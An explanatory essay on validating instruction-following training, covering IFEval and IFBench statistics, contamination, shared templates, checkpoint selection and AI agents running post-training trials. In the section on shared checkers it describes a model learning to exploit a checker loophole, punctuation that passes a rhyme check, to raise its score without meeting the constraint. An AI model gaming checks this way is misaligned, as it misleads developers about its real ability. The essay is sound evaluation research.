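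The judged answers were a much better guide. The 100 requests were enough to reject the early checkpoints, but not to rank the later ones. Epoch 11 won 52.8% of the held-out comparisons, far more than epochs 10 and 12, but scored only a point or two higher than them on AlpacaEval. With 100 comparisons the standard error is about 5 points, so some of its held-out lead was luck. From epoch 7 onwards, every checkpoint scored between 28.1% and 30.8% on AlpacaEval, and the last one scored highest. This fits Chang, Zhang and Wu's results in mathematics, where the last checkpoint was also hard to beat.

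### How big does a difference have to be?

If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on IFEval's 541 prompts has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. A score of 47% on a sample of 50 prompts has a standard error of 7 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 61%.

For two checkpoints that both score around 80%, treating the scores as independent would give their difference a standard error of 2.4 points. That is too pessimistic, because both checkpoints answer the same prompts and agree on most of them. A paired comparison looks only at the prompts on which they differ. If checkpoint A alone passes $b$ prompts and checkpoint B alone passes $c$, then

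$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose checkpoints A and B differ on 60 prompts, of which A passes 36 and B passes 24. The gap is $12/541$, or 2.2 points, with a standard error of 1.4. If the two were equally good, each of the 60 prompts would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 16% of the time. That probability falls below 5% once the split reaches 39 to 21, a gap of 3.3 points.

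*SciIF* reports that after training, Qwen3-8B began passing 48 prompts it had failed before and began failing 33 it had passed. The same calculation on these real results gives the trained model's 2.8-point lead a standard error of 1.7 points. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time.

Smaller differences take far more prompts to detect. If two checkpoints disagree on 11% of prompts, as in the example with 60, detecting a true gap of one point at two standard errors requires about 4,400 prompts, eight times as many as IFEval has. A developer can generate more from the same templates, but the extra prompts won't test other kinds of constraint.

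Pairing shows whether one checkpoint is better than another. Comparing training recipes is harder, because the same recipe produces a different model with each random seed. The seed sets the order of the training examples, among other things, and the resulting models pass slightly different sets of prompts.

*ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of this variation. Four AI agent systems each post-trained two small Qwen models twice, with IFEval as the target. The standard deviation between the two runs ranged from 0.92 to 1.85 points, so the paired runs differed by 6 to 12 of the 459 test prompts. The pooled standard deviation across all eight pairs is about 1.4 points. This probably overstates the effect of the seed, since an agent may also choose different data the second time.

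When scores from the same recipe have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the difference between two such models has a standard deviation of 2.0 points. With one run of each recipe, a 2.2-point lead for the new one is therefore weak evidence that it is better. Averaging five runs of each would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 0.9 points, but every extra run requires a full round of training, so developers often skip them.

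### Choosing between datasets

The quality of a synthetic dataset is hard to judge by looking at it. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, asked whether a fixed budget buys better training data from a strong model or from a weaker, cheaper one. The computation needed to write a token grows in proportion to a model's number of parameters $P$. For answers of equal length, the number of answers per question that each model can write for the same cost is therefore related by

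$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\, S_{\text{strong}}$$

Gemma2 9B can write three answers for every one from Gemma2 27B, which can make up for its lower accuracy. If the 27B model solves a problem 40% of the time and the 9B model 20%, the chance that at least one of three independent 9B attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%.

Bansal and colleagues compared the two datasets on competition mathematics and kept only solutions with the right final answer. At the smaller of two budgets, the weaker model's data covered 11% more of the problems and had 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. It also had more false positives, solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and human raters put the difference at 7%. Because the first two measurements favored the weaker model's data and the third favored the stronger model's, Bansal and colleagues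 had to train models on both datasets and test them to learn which was better. Gemma 7B did about 6% better, in relative terms, with the weaker model's data, and the two Gemma2 models themselves also did better with it.

The answer depends on the task. In programming, the stronger model's data was better for Gemma 7B at the larger budget. For constraints, the nearest evidence is AutoIF, where GPT-4's data raised Qwen2-7B's IFEval score far more than Qwen2-72B's data did. But GPT-4's dataset was more than twice as large, and the comparison didn't match costs. A developer choosing a teacher for constraint data would have to train on data from each candidate and compare the results on a benchmark like IFEval.

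The choice of validation benchmark can decide which dataset wins. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, models trained on a carefully chosen tenth of the data beat those trained on all of it in judged comparisons, whichever of five selection methods did the choosing. On IFEval the full dataset always won, as three of the four combinations of model and data show here. The scores are averages of IFEval's four metrics:

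| Model and dataset | Full data | Best 10% subset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 48.8 | 42.4 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 41.7 | 38.4 |
| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 50.9 | 48.5 |

A score near 45% has a standard error of about 2 points, so only the first of these gaps is convincing by itself, but all four are in the same direction. The full dataset's advantage could come from its broader coverage, as the paper suggests, or from more training. Every model trained for three epochs, so the models trained on the full dataset took about ten times as many steps as the subset models. Training the subset models for 30 epochs would help separate the two explanations.

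Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, compared larger datasets, and reduced the influence of luck by averaging each score over five seeds. Their method, WebR, turns web pages into training examples. They trained Llama 3 8B on several sets of 100,000 examples with answers from GPT-4o mini. "IT Mix" combines requests from existing datasets, and Magpie's requests come from a model that received only an empty chat template. The IFEval scores are strict and prompt-level:

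| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT Mix | 30.4 | 28.0 | 43.3 |
| Magpie | 32.6 | 28.0 | 36.8 |
| WebR | 34.4 | 31.1 | 43.8 |
| Half IT Mix, half WebR | 35.0 | 34.2 | 48.1 |

A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would choose Magpie over IT Mix and lose 6.5 points on IFEval. The 8-billion-parameter Magpie model in Lambert and colleagues' comparison also scored well on preference but poorly on constraint following. Mixing IT Mix and WebR raised the IFEval score by more than four points without adding any examples, possibly because the two sources cover different kinds of request.

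Jiang and colleagues also used IFEval to choose the design of WebR, together with AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and several tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. WebR produces two kinds of example. In one, the prompt contains a web page and a request to rewrite it. In the other, a model guesses what request the page could answer, then writes and refines an answer. Jiang and colleagues tried several ratios and chose two rewriting examples for each example of the other kind. On IFEval, every ratio that included both kinds scored between 42.9% and 43.6%, a spread of about four prompts, so the IFEval scores were almost no help in choosing among these ratios. They did help rule out using rewriting examples alone, which scored 39.6%.

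Two other design choices, the refinement step and the personas that guided the requests, each lowered the IFEval score by about one point. Jiang and colleagues kept both because removing them would have lowered other scores. A single IFEval score has a standard error of about 2 points, so they had little reason to accept losses on other benchmarks for a one-point gain.

### Noticing damage from other training

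Further training can change skills that the new data doesn't exercise. Software engineers rerun old tests after every change to a program, which they call regression testing. Rerunning IFEval or IFBench can similarly reveal changes in a model's ability to follow instructions.

In Huang and colleagues' study, voters preferred the retrained assistant from MiniMax's agent to the first version, but the retrained one passed 26 fewer of IFBench's 300 prompts, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Someone who looked only at the votes would have considered the retraining a success.

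Training a model to reason is also likely to weaken its instruction following. A reward based only on the final answer to a mathematics problem does nothing to preserve the model's ability to keep to a requested format. Long reasoning can also put thousands of tokens between the user's instruction and the answer. WebR's ratios show a mild version of the trade-off. The model trained only on rewriting examples scored highest of all the ratios on MATH, a set of competition problems, and lowest on IFEval. The base model scored only 16.3% on IFEval, though, so this model had learned less about following constraints than the others had, rather than forgetting how to follow them.

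A model's IFEval score may also drop after reasoning training because the evaluation software runs the checkers on the model's thinking as well as its answer. Developers should rule this out before attributing the drop to the training.

Training a model to follow instructions can also weaken its other skills. Training on 4,000 examples from *Instruct-SkillMix* made Mistral 7B much better at open-ended requests, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 38.0% to 31.8%. IFEval can't detect a loss like that, so developers need to test other skills alongside it.

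Even training that targets IFEval can lower a model's score on it. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-4B-Instruct scored 82.8% before any further training. The coding agent Claude Code, one of the four systems, tried twice to improve it, and the resulting models averaged 80.6%. The rules required each system to submit a model it had trained, so Claude Code could not submit the original. Developers don't have this restriction and should always include the starting checkpoint among the candidates.

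### Eight trials by an AI agent

AI agents now make many of these decisions. Yao and colleagues' own system, ImproveAnyTask, is a harness, a program that takes agents through repeated rounds of diagnosing errors, preparing data, training and testing. In its longest experiment, it had 100 hours and the equivalent of eight H20 GPUs to improve Qwen3.5-4B-Base on IFEval.

Yao and colleagues divided IFEval's 541 prompts into 82 for validation and 459 for testing, and the agents saw only the validation results. If a new checkpoint improved the validation score, the next trial started from it. Otherwise the next trial went back to the previous checkpoint. There were eight trials:

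| Trial | Started from | Training data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base model | Tülu 3's persona prompts with constraints | 29,900 |
| 2 | Trial 1 | Persona prompts, plus the best of six answers to other requests | 55,998 |
| 3 | Trial 2 | As in trial 2, plus general instruction data from NVIDIA | 69,900 |
| 4 | Trial 3 | New examples aimed at the model's errors, with some earlier data | 36,299 |
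| 5 | Trial 3 | All of trial 3's data, plus new examples aimed at errors | 93,000 |
| 6 | Trial 5 | Trial 5's data, plus examples for the remaining errors | 107,000 |
| 7 | Trial 6 | Answers with reasoning about the constraints and a self-check | 20,000 |
| 8 | Trial 7 | More of the same, aimed at exact counts and wording | 24,500 |

The base model scored 66.7% on the test prompts. Trial 2 reached 74.5% and trial 3 reached 74.7%, a difference of one prompt, so the NVIDIA data had no measurable benefit.

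In trial 4, the harness targeted the model's mistakes with letter and keyword counts, punctuation, capitals and the number of sentences. It produced about 23,400 examples of these and kept only answers that passed the checkers. Accuracy fell, so the harness discarded the checkpoint and returned to the one from trial 3. In trial 5, it used a similar number of targeted examples, but this time added them to trial 3's full mix. The resulting model became the starting point for trial 6.

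Targeted examples probably work better when added to broad data than when they replace most of it, which agrees with the results for full datasets and selected subsets. However, trial 5 also used twice the learning rate of trial 4, which may explain part of the difference between them.

Trial 7 scored 85.2%. Its training data included 2,575 worked examples of reasoning from a larger Qwen model and about 18,000 checked answers with explanations of how each constraint was met. The gain over trial 3 is 48 prompts, or about four standard errors even without pairing results by prompt, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluation settings stayed the same, with the model's thinking mode off.

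Trial 8 then scored 83.0%, passing ten fewer prompts than trial 7. That difference is less than one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent, so the eighth model may be no worse than the seventh. Keeping the seventh was still sensible because nothing suggested the eighth was better.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to know when to stop. In the main experiments, Yao and colleagues stopped after 24 hours or three rounds of training, and a run stopped at that point would have scored about 74.5%. A common rule is to stop after two or three trials without a clear gain. That rule would have ended this run at trial 4, more than ten points below the model's later score. But this was a single run, and another might not have improved after the plateau.

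The 82 validation prompts were too few to measure small differences reliably. Each prompt was worth 1.2 points, and the standard error at these accuracies was between 4 and 5 points. The harness could detect a jump like the one in trial 7, but it could easily reject a checkpoint that was truly two points better or accept one that was two points worse. The final score comes from the other 459 prompts, so it isn't inflated by selecting checkpoints that did well on the 82 by chance, although both sets share the same 25 templates.

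### Two prompts out of fifty

Another agent lost much of its time because it used a smaller validation sample. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on 36 long research and engineering tasks. In one task, the agent had to raise the IFEval score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by choosing up to 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000 taken from Tülu 3's SFT data. It could change only the selection of examples, not the training settings.

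DeepSeek V4 Pro made 15 attempts in its best run. In the second round, the model it was training scored 52% on a sample of 50 prompts (26 prompts), against 48% (24 prompts) for the original model. DeepSeek treated this difference as a real improvement and spent the next six rounds, each with at least 20 minutes of training, trying to match or beat the 52% score. An error in the evaluation script, which sometimes returned old cached results, added to the confusion in the early rounds. After the run, DeepSeek wrote a file of lessons for later tasks.

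Then it switched to all 541 prompts, which reduced the standard error from 7 points to 2.1. The original model scored 47.3%, and no selection of training data had beaten it. The best result, from a single update of the model's weights on eight examples, matched that score. The two-prompt lead had taken up at least two hours of training, while DeepSeek suggests in its notes allowing ten minutes for a full evaluation.

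DeepSeek's explanation was that the fixed training settings were too aggressive for a model that already followed instructions well. This is plausible, but the task did not allow it to test other settings. It also listed two problems with its selections. It had searched for prompts that mentioned constraints without checking whether the answers met them, and the pool had no examples for some of IFEval's templates, such as using a keyword a set number of times.

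Its advice for later runs is sound. It recommends testing the original model first, using 50 prompts to catch crashes and obvious failures, and running a full evaluation before any important decision. If four quite different attempts in a row all score below that model and within about two standard errors of one another, it recommends no longer refining the selection and checking whether the training settings, the pool or the metric is at fault.

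Agents also differ in how well they keep a good result they have found. Li and colleagues measured how much of each run's best score the final submission retained. Averaged over all 36 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 retained 98.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro retained 80.4%. Li and colleagues later had another model improve the harness automatically, and among other instructions it added one to restore the best version before finishing.

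## When does a validation score stop predicting behaviour on new instructions?

A validation score predicts how a model will handle new instructions only if nothing specific to the validation set has shaped the model. Four things commonly break that condition:

- **Copied prompts:** the training data contains the benchmark's own prompts, word for word or lightly reworded.
- **Shared templates:** the training prompts are new, but they use the benchmark's constraint templates.
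- **Shared checkers:** the same program filters the training data, supplies the reward and computes the score.
- **Repeated selection:** developers compare many checkpoints on one set of prompts and keep the winner.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take planted shortcuts, also distinguishes test information that reaches a model through its data from information gained by repeatedly querying one held-out set.

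### What an overlap check finds

Developers usually look for contamination by comparing *n-grams*, runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. Dong, Lu and colleagues compared AutoIF's training data with IFEval's prompts using 13-grams. The overlap was 2.9% to 3.6%, depending on which model had written the data, against 4.8% for the collection of real conversations that supplied the requests. They also had a language model look for reworded test prompts, and it flagged two. They concluded that contamination was not a concern.

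That is convincing about copying, but their training examples include "Keep your response under twenty words" and "using exactly 20 words", which closely resemble IFEval's word limits. As with Tülu 3's data, an n-gram check can't detect this similarity. For example, "Use at most 100 words" and "Use at most 120 words" share only three consecutive words. A search for reworded prompts also misses it, because a new request with a familiar constraint isn't a rewording of any test prompt.

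Lambert and colleagues also tried comparing embeddings, numerical representations of a text's meaning, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a prompt on a similar subject. Their own n-gram check did find copying from other benchmarks, and they removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset because it overlapped with MATH. The five datasets they cleaned and republished had overlapped with tests of mathematics, code or safety, but not with IFEval. Copied IFEval prompts are therefore probably a minor problem in open training data, though outsiders can't check the training data of closed models.

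### What shared templates are worth

Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model scored 19 points lower on IFEval without the persona data, which covers all 25 of IFEval's templates. After development ended, Lambert and colleagues also ran the full model, that version and versions without other parts of the data on IFEval-OOD:

| SFT data | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 72.8 | 17.6 |
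| Without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 |
| Without WildChat conversations | 70.1 | 20.8 |
| Without safety data | 71.0 | 17.6 |
| Without mathematics data | 70.6 | 18.3 |

The full mix has the best IFEval score of the five and ties for the worst IFEval-OOD score. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their data choices overfit to IFEval. With roughly five prompts per constraint, IFEval-OOD has a standard error of two or three points, so the order in the last column means little, but the contrast in the second row is much too large to be noise. The persona data taught the model to meet IFEval's constraints and did little or nothing to help it meet those in IFEval-OOD.

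DPO raised the same model's score on IFEval-OOD from 17.6 to 23.9, so the benchmark is not too hard for a model of this size to show improvement.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested the effect of shared templates more directly. They ran reinforcement learning several times, starting each run from Tülu 3 8B after DPO. Every run used all 29 IFTrain templates plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on how many were included. Training on more of a benchmark's own templates can therefore raise scores on it with little benefit elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show what the first few IFEval templates contribute, because every run included at least five.

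IFTrain and IFBench are not completely separate either. One constraint is in both lists, and several others are close relatives:

| IFTrain, for training | IFBench, for testing |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword in the n-th sentence as its m-th word | The same constraint |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
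| Repeat the request unchanged and don't answer it | Repeat it with the first word changed and don't answer it |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Never repeat a word | Never repeat a word more than N times |

If IFBench's 300 prompts were spread evenly over its 58 templates, these six would account for about 31 prompts. The main IF-RLVR run increased the number of passed prompts by about 57. The overlap could therefore explain a good part of the gain, but not all of it. IFBench scores after training on IFTrain probably overstate how well a model handles completely new constraints.

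### New values and missing categories

A model can also be tested on a template it saw in training, but with new values. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same checkpoint with three ranges of values and tested it on IFEval's templates. In the first setting, the training and test values did not overlap. For "at most N sentences", for example, they drew N from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in testing. In the second setting, the two ranges were the same, and in the third, the training range was wider and included the test range.

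Training on a disjoint range of values gave consistently lower scores than training on the identical or wider range. The wider range did about as well as the identical one, and often better. So the model had learned something more specific than "keep to the stated limit", and a validation set that reuses the training values will overstate how well it handles other values. Difficulty may explain some of the difference, because many answers stay under 30 sentences anyway, so training with a high limit gives a model little practice in stopping early.

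In another set of runs, Pyatkin and colleagues left out one group of IFEval's constraints at a time. The table shows how much there was to learn in each group, using scores from before and after the main IF-RLVR run:

| Group left out | Score before IF-RLVR | Score after, with all groups | Effect of leaving it out on total IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 68.6 | 89.3 | Among the two largest losses |
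| Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 | Among the two largest losses |
| Letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 | Hardly any |
| Detectable format | 94.2 | 99.2 | Hardly any |

When training left out the letter-case or format constraints, the model still scored about 89.65 on IFEval. The format result isn't surprising, since the model already met 94% of those constraints before training. Letter case had nine points to gain, so training on other constraints may have helped there, or the group may have too few prompts to affect the total score. The model evidently needs direct training on length and keyword constraints. A developer who trains on neither and validates only on format would get a high score that barely predicts how well the model follows word limits.

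### Is it wrong to practise for the test?

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) define "training on the test task" as using knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. They distinguish it from training on leaked test data and don't consider it malpractice. Tülu 3's persona prompts fit the definition well. Users do ask for word limits, and a model that has practised them is more useful.

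They object to what people infer from the scores. Models differ in how much they have been trained on task-relevant data, so a score reflects both general ability and this training. If model A beats model B, A may be more capable or may only have had more of this training. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it, which evens out the difference in training.

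Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems illustrate the result with the knowledge test MMLU. Newer models seem to get higher accuracy than older ones from the same amount of pretraining computation, but after the adjustment, both groups follow the same curve. Accuracy also starts to rise at a much smaller model size, so what looked like a sudden new ability in large models was partly due to small models' lack of practice. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends making such preparation a default part of benchmarking.

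The argument applies to IFEval, but the remedy of giving every model extra training shows only which model is the best starting point for training on constraints. Every model has then been trained on the familiar instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which finished model will follow an unfamiliar one.

Comparisons between training methods often meet the condition of equal preparation without anyone planning it. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters on Tülu 3's persona examples and used IFEval as the target. Rebalancing the finished adapters' weights raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 67.0% to 71.4%. Both versions of the adapters had the same training data, so the comparison between them is fair. However, we can't tell from IFEval whether the 4.4-point gain carries over to constraints outside its 25 templates.

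### When one checker does every job

For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think model, Ettinger and colleagues used about 359,000 constraint prompts in a supervised fine-tuning mix of 2.27 million. They kept only answers that passed the checker for each constraint, and later used checkers to compute the reward in reinforcement learning. They also used IFEval to choose data. In a trial on an older model, adding up to 100,000 persona examples to a base mix raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4.

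If the test uses the same checkers as the training, it can't reveal their mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of answers that truly meet a constraint, $a$ the share of these that the checker wrongly rejects, and $b$ the share of bad answers that it wrongly accepts. The measured score is

$$s = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

Training against the checker can raise $s$ by changing $p$, $a$ or $b$. Suppose $p$ stays at 80%, $a$ falls from 6% to 0 because the model learns the formatting the checker accepts, and $b$ rises from 5% to 25% because the model learns to exploit a loophole. The score then rises from 76.2% to 85.0%, even though the model meets no more constraints than before.

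AutoIF's published examples include a checker with such a loophole. The instruction asks for a five-line verse that rhymes AABBA. The checker compares only the last character of each line, which doesn't show whether the lines rhyme, and it looks for the pattern AAABB instead. The accompanying poem about decision trees doesn't rhyme AABBA, but it passes because its first three lines end in commas and its last two in full stops.

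If this program also supplied the reward and the final score, a model could learn to punctuate its lines this way and appear to have mastered the rhyme scheme. Dong, Lu and colleagues tested their models with IFEval's own checkers and FollowBench's LLM judge, so this error could not inflate their results. Separately written test checkers catch errors found in only one program but miss mistakes that both programmers make, so a person should also read a sample of the answers that passed.

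### The best of twenty checkpoints

Suppose that a developer saves 20 checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them on IFEval's 541 prompts. Each score has a standard error of 1.7 points, so some will land above 80% by luck, and the developer keeps the highest. The winner's expected score is approximately

$$80\% + e_k \times \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here $e_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 for $k=20$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two checkpoints' results on the same prompt. If their errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the winner looks 3.2 points better than it is.

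In practice, checkpoints from one run fail many of the same prompts. A prompt that defeats all of them lowers every score equally and can't help one to win. If two checkpoints disagree on 60 of the 541 prompts, $1-\rho$ is about 0.35, and the inflation drops to 1.9 points:

| Checkpoints compared | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, 60 disagreements per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
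| 5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 2.5 |

The inflation in the winning checkpoint's score grows slowly with the number of candidates but quickly as the validation set shrinks. With 50 prompts and 20 equally good checkpoints whose errors are independent, the winner would score more than ten points above its true accuracy. If some checkpoints really are better than others, the developer can get a better model by choosing the top scorer, and less of the winner's score is due to luck.

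Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter SFT model with five random seeds and kept the best. Its average over the development benchmarks was 0.2 points above the mean of the five. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the best of three seeds was 1.1 points above the mean. Some of that lead may be luck, but it is small compared with the effect of shared templates.

The calculation assumes that the candidates exist before anyone sees a score. Developers who study the failures and write new training data to fix them get far more information from the same prompts. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) automates this process. One model writes practice questions for a second model and is rewarded according to an estimate of how much each question would improve the second model's answers on a small development set of science problems. The second model never trains on the development problems,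 but they influence its training throughout. It also improved by a relative 20% or more on competition mathematics, so heavy use of a development set can produce gains that carry over to other tasks. Only other benchmarks could show this, because the development set had become part of the training.

IFEval comes as one public file with no separate validation and test parts, so it is easy to use the same prompts for both purposes. A developer does this by choosing a checkpoint on the 541 prompts and then publishing its score on them. Splitting the file, as Yao and colleagues did for their AI agents, keeps the validation and test prompts separate, but both parts still share the same templates.

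### Tülu 3's unseen suite, and what came after

Lambert and colleagues reserved an unseen test for the final evaluation of every skill in Tülu 3's development suite except safety. They paired MATH with DeepMind Mathematics, HumanEval with BigCodeBench, and IFEval with IFEval-OOD. They designed the unseen tasks independently of the development ones and dropped every training dataset that their n-gram check found contaminated with an unseen benchmark.

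Most of their decisions generalized to the unseen benchmarks. From the SFT checkpoint to the finished 8-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 64.9 to 68.8 on the development benchmarks, with one per skill, and from 29.9 to 32.4 on their unseen counterparts. The unseen suite also revealed problems that the development scores had not, including the overfitting to IFEval. In mathematics, the models had learned to write in LaTeX, a typesetting format that MATH often requires. They kept doing so on DeepMind Mathematics, where it often interfered with their reasoning and with extracting their answers.

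An unseen suite stops predicting behaviour on new instructions once developers start working with its results. All six constraints that Lambert and colleagues print as examples from IFEval-OOD reappear in IFBench, now a public benchmark and a common target. Ettinger and colleagues list IFBench beside IFEval in OLMo 3's post-training suite. They used their evaluation suite to pick candidate checkpoints, then tried the candidates on informal questions before the final choice. IFBench was therefore probably not an untouched test for OLMo 3. It still added information, because four models in their comparison scored between 85.3 and 85.8 on IFEval but between 31.3 and 57.7 on IFBench.

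OLMo 3 has held-out benchmarks for its base model, but none tests instruction following. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a later open recipe, keeps OLMo 2's division between development and held-out benchmarks for its own base model, and neither group includes an instruction-following test. Open developers still hold out benchmarks for knowledge and mathematics, but these two recipes don't do the same for constraints.

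### A validation protocol

Suppose a developer wants to train an 8-billion-parameter model with IF-RLVR and find out how well it follows new constraints. IFEval and IFTrain together provide 54 templates. Nobody on the project has trained on IFBench or looked at the model's scores on it.

1. **Split by template.** The developer trains on 44 of the templates, validates on the other ten, and reserves IFBench for the end, without the six templates that have a twin or close relative in IFTrain. Related templates within the 54 must also stay on the same side. The validation constraints should still draw on skills that the training covers. As *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, points out, gains may reflect template reuse if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, while a lack of gains means little if the two are unrelated. The experiments on Tülu 3 and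 IFBench support splitting by template. The numbers 44 and ten are a judgement.

2. **Vary the values and the wording.** Training uses a wide range of values, and validation includes some values outside it. Each validation constraint comes in several phrasings. The value-range experiment supports the wide training range. The drops that Dong, Zhang and colleagues found on reworded IFEval prompts are a good reason to vary the phrasing, but they did not test whether a more varied validation set leads to better choices of checkpoint.

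3. **Fix the selection rule before seeing any scores.** For instance, the developer will compare 20 checkpoints and the starting model on 400 validation prompts, 40 per template, by strict prompt-level accuracy. The last checkpoint wins unless another beats it by two standard errors in a paired comparison. This step rests on the arithmetic of selection and on the earlier finding that the last checkpoint is hard to beat. None of the experiments compares developers who fixed their rule with developers who didn't.

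4. **Measure response quality as well.** An LLM judge that sees the constraints compares each candidate's answers with the starting model's, and the developer rejects any candidate that loses clearly, whatever its constraint score. The experiments on reward hacking give strong support for having such a measure. The right threshold depends on the product.

5. **Report once, on the untouched constraints.** The developer runs the starting model and the chosen checkpoint on the reserved part of IFBench and publishes both scores. The difference between them is more informative than the drop from validation to test, because IFBench's constraints may simply be harder. Someone also reads about 100 of the passing answers to look for loopholes. Tülu 3 is a good example of what a late test can reveal, but it is a single project.

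The number of templates matters more in the final test than the number of prompts, because prompts with the same template tend to pass or fail together. If each template has $m$ prompts and the results of two such prompts have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ prompts carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Take 300 prompts, a score of 50% and an assumed correlation of 0.3. With ten templates, the effective number of prompts is 31, and the standard error for new templates of the same kind is 9 points. With 50 templates, the effective number is 120 and the standard error is 4.6 points. The usual formula gives 2.9 in both cases, because it covers only new prompts with the same templates.

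If a developer changes the training because of a disappointing IFBench result, IFBench has become a validation set for that project, and the next report needs constraints that nobody on the project has used.
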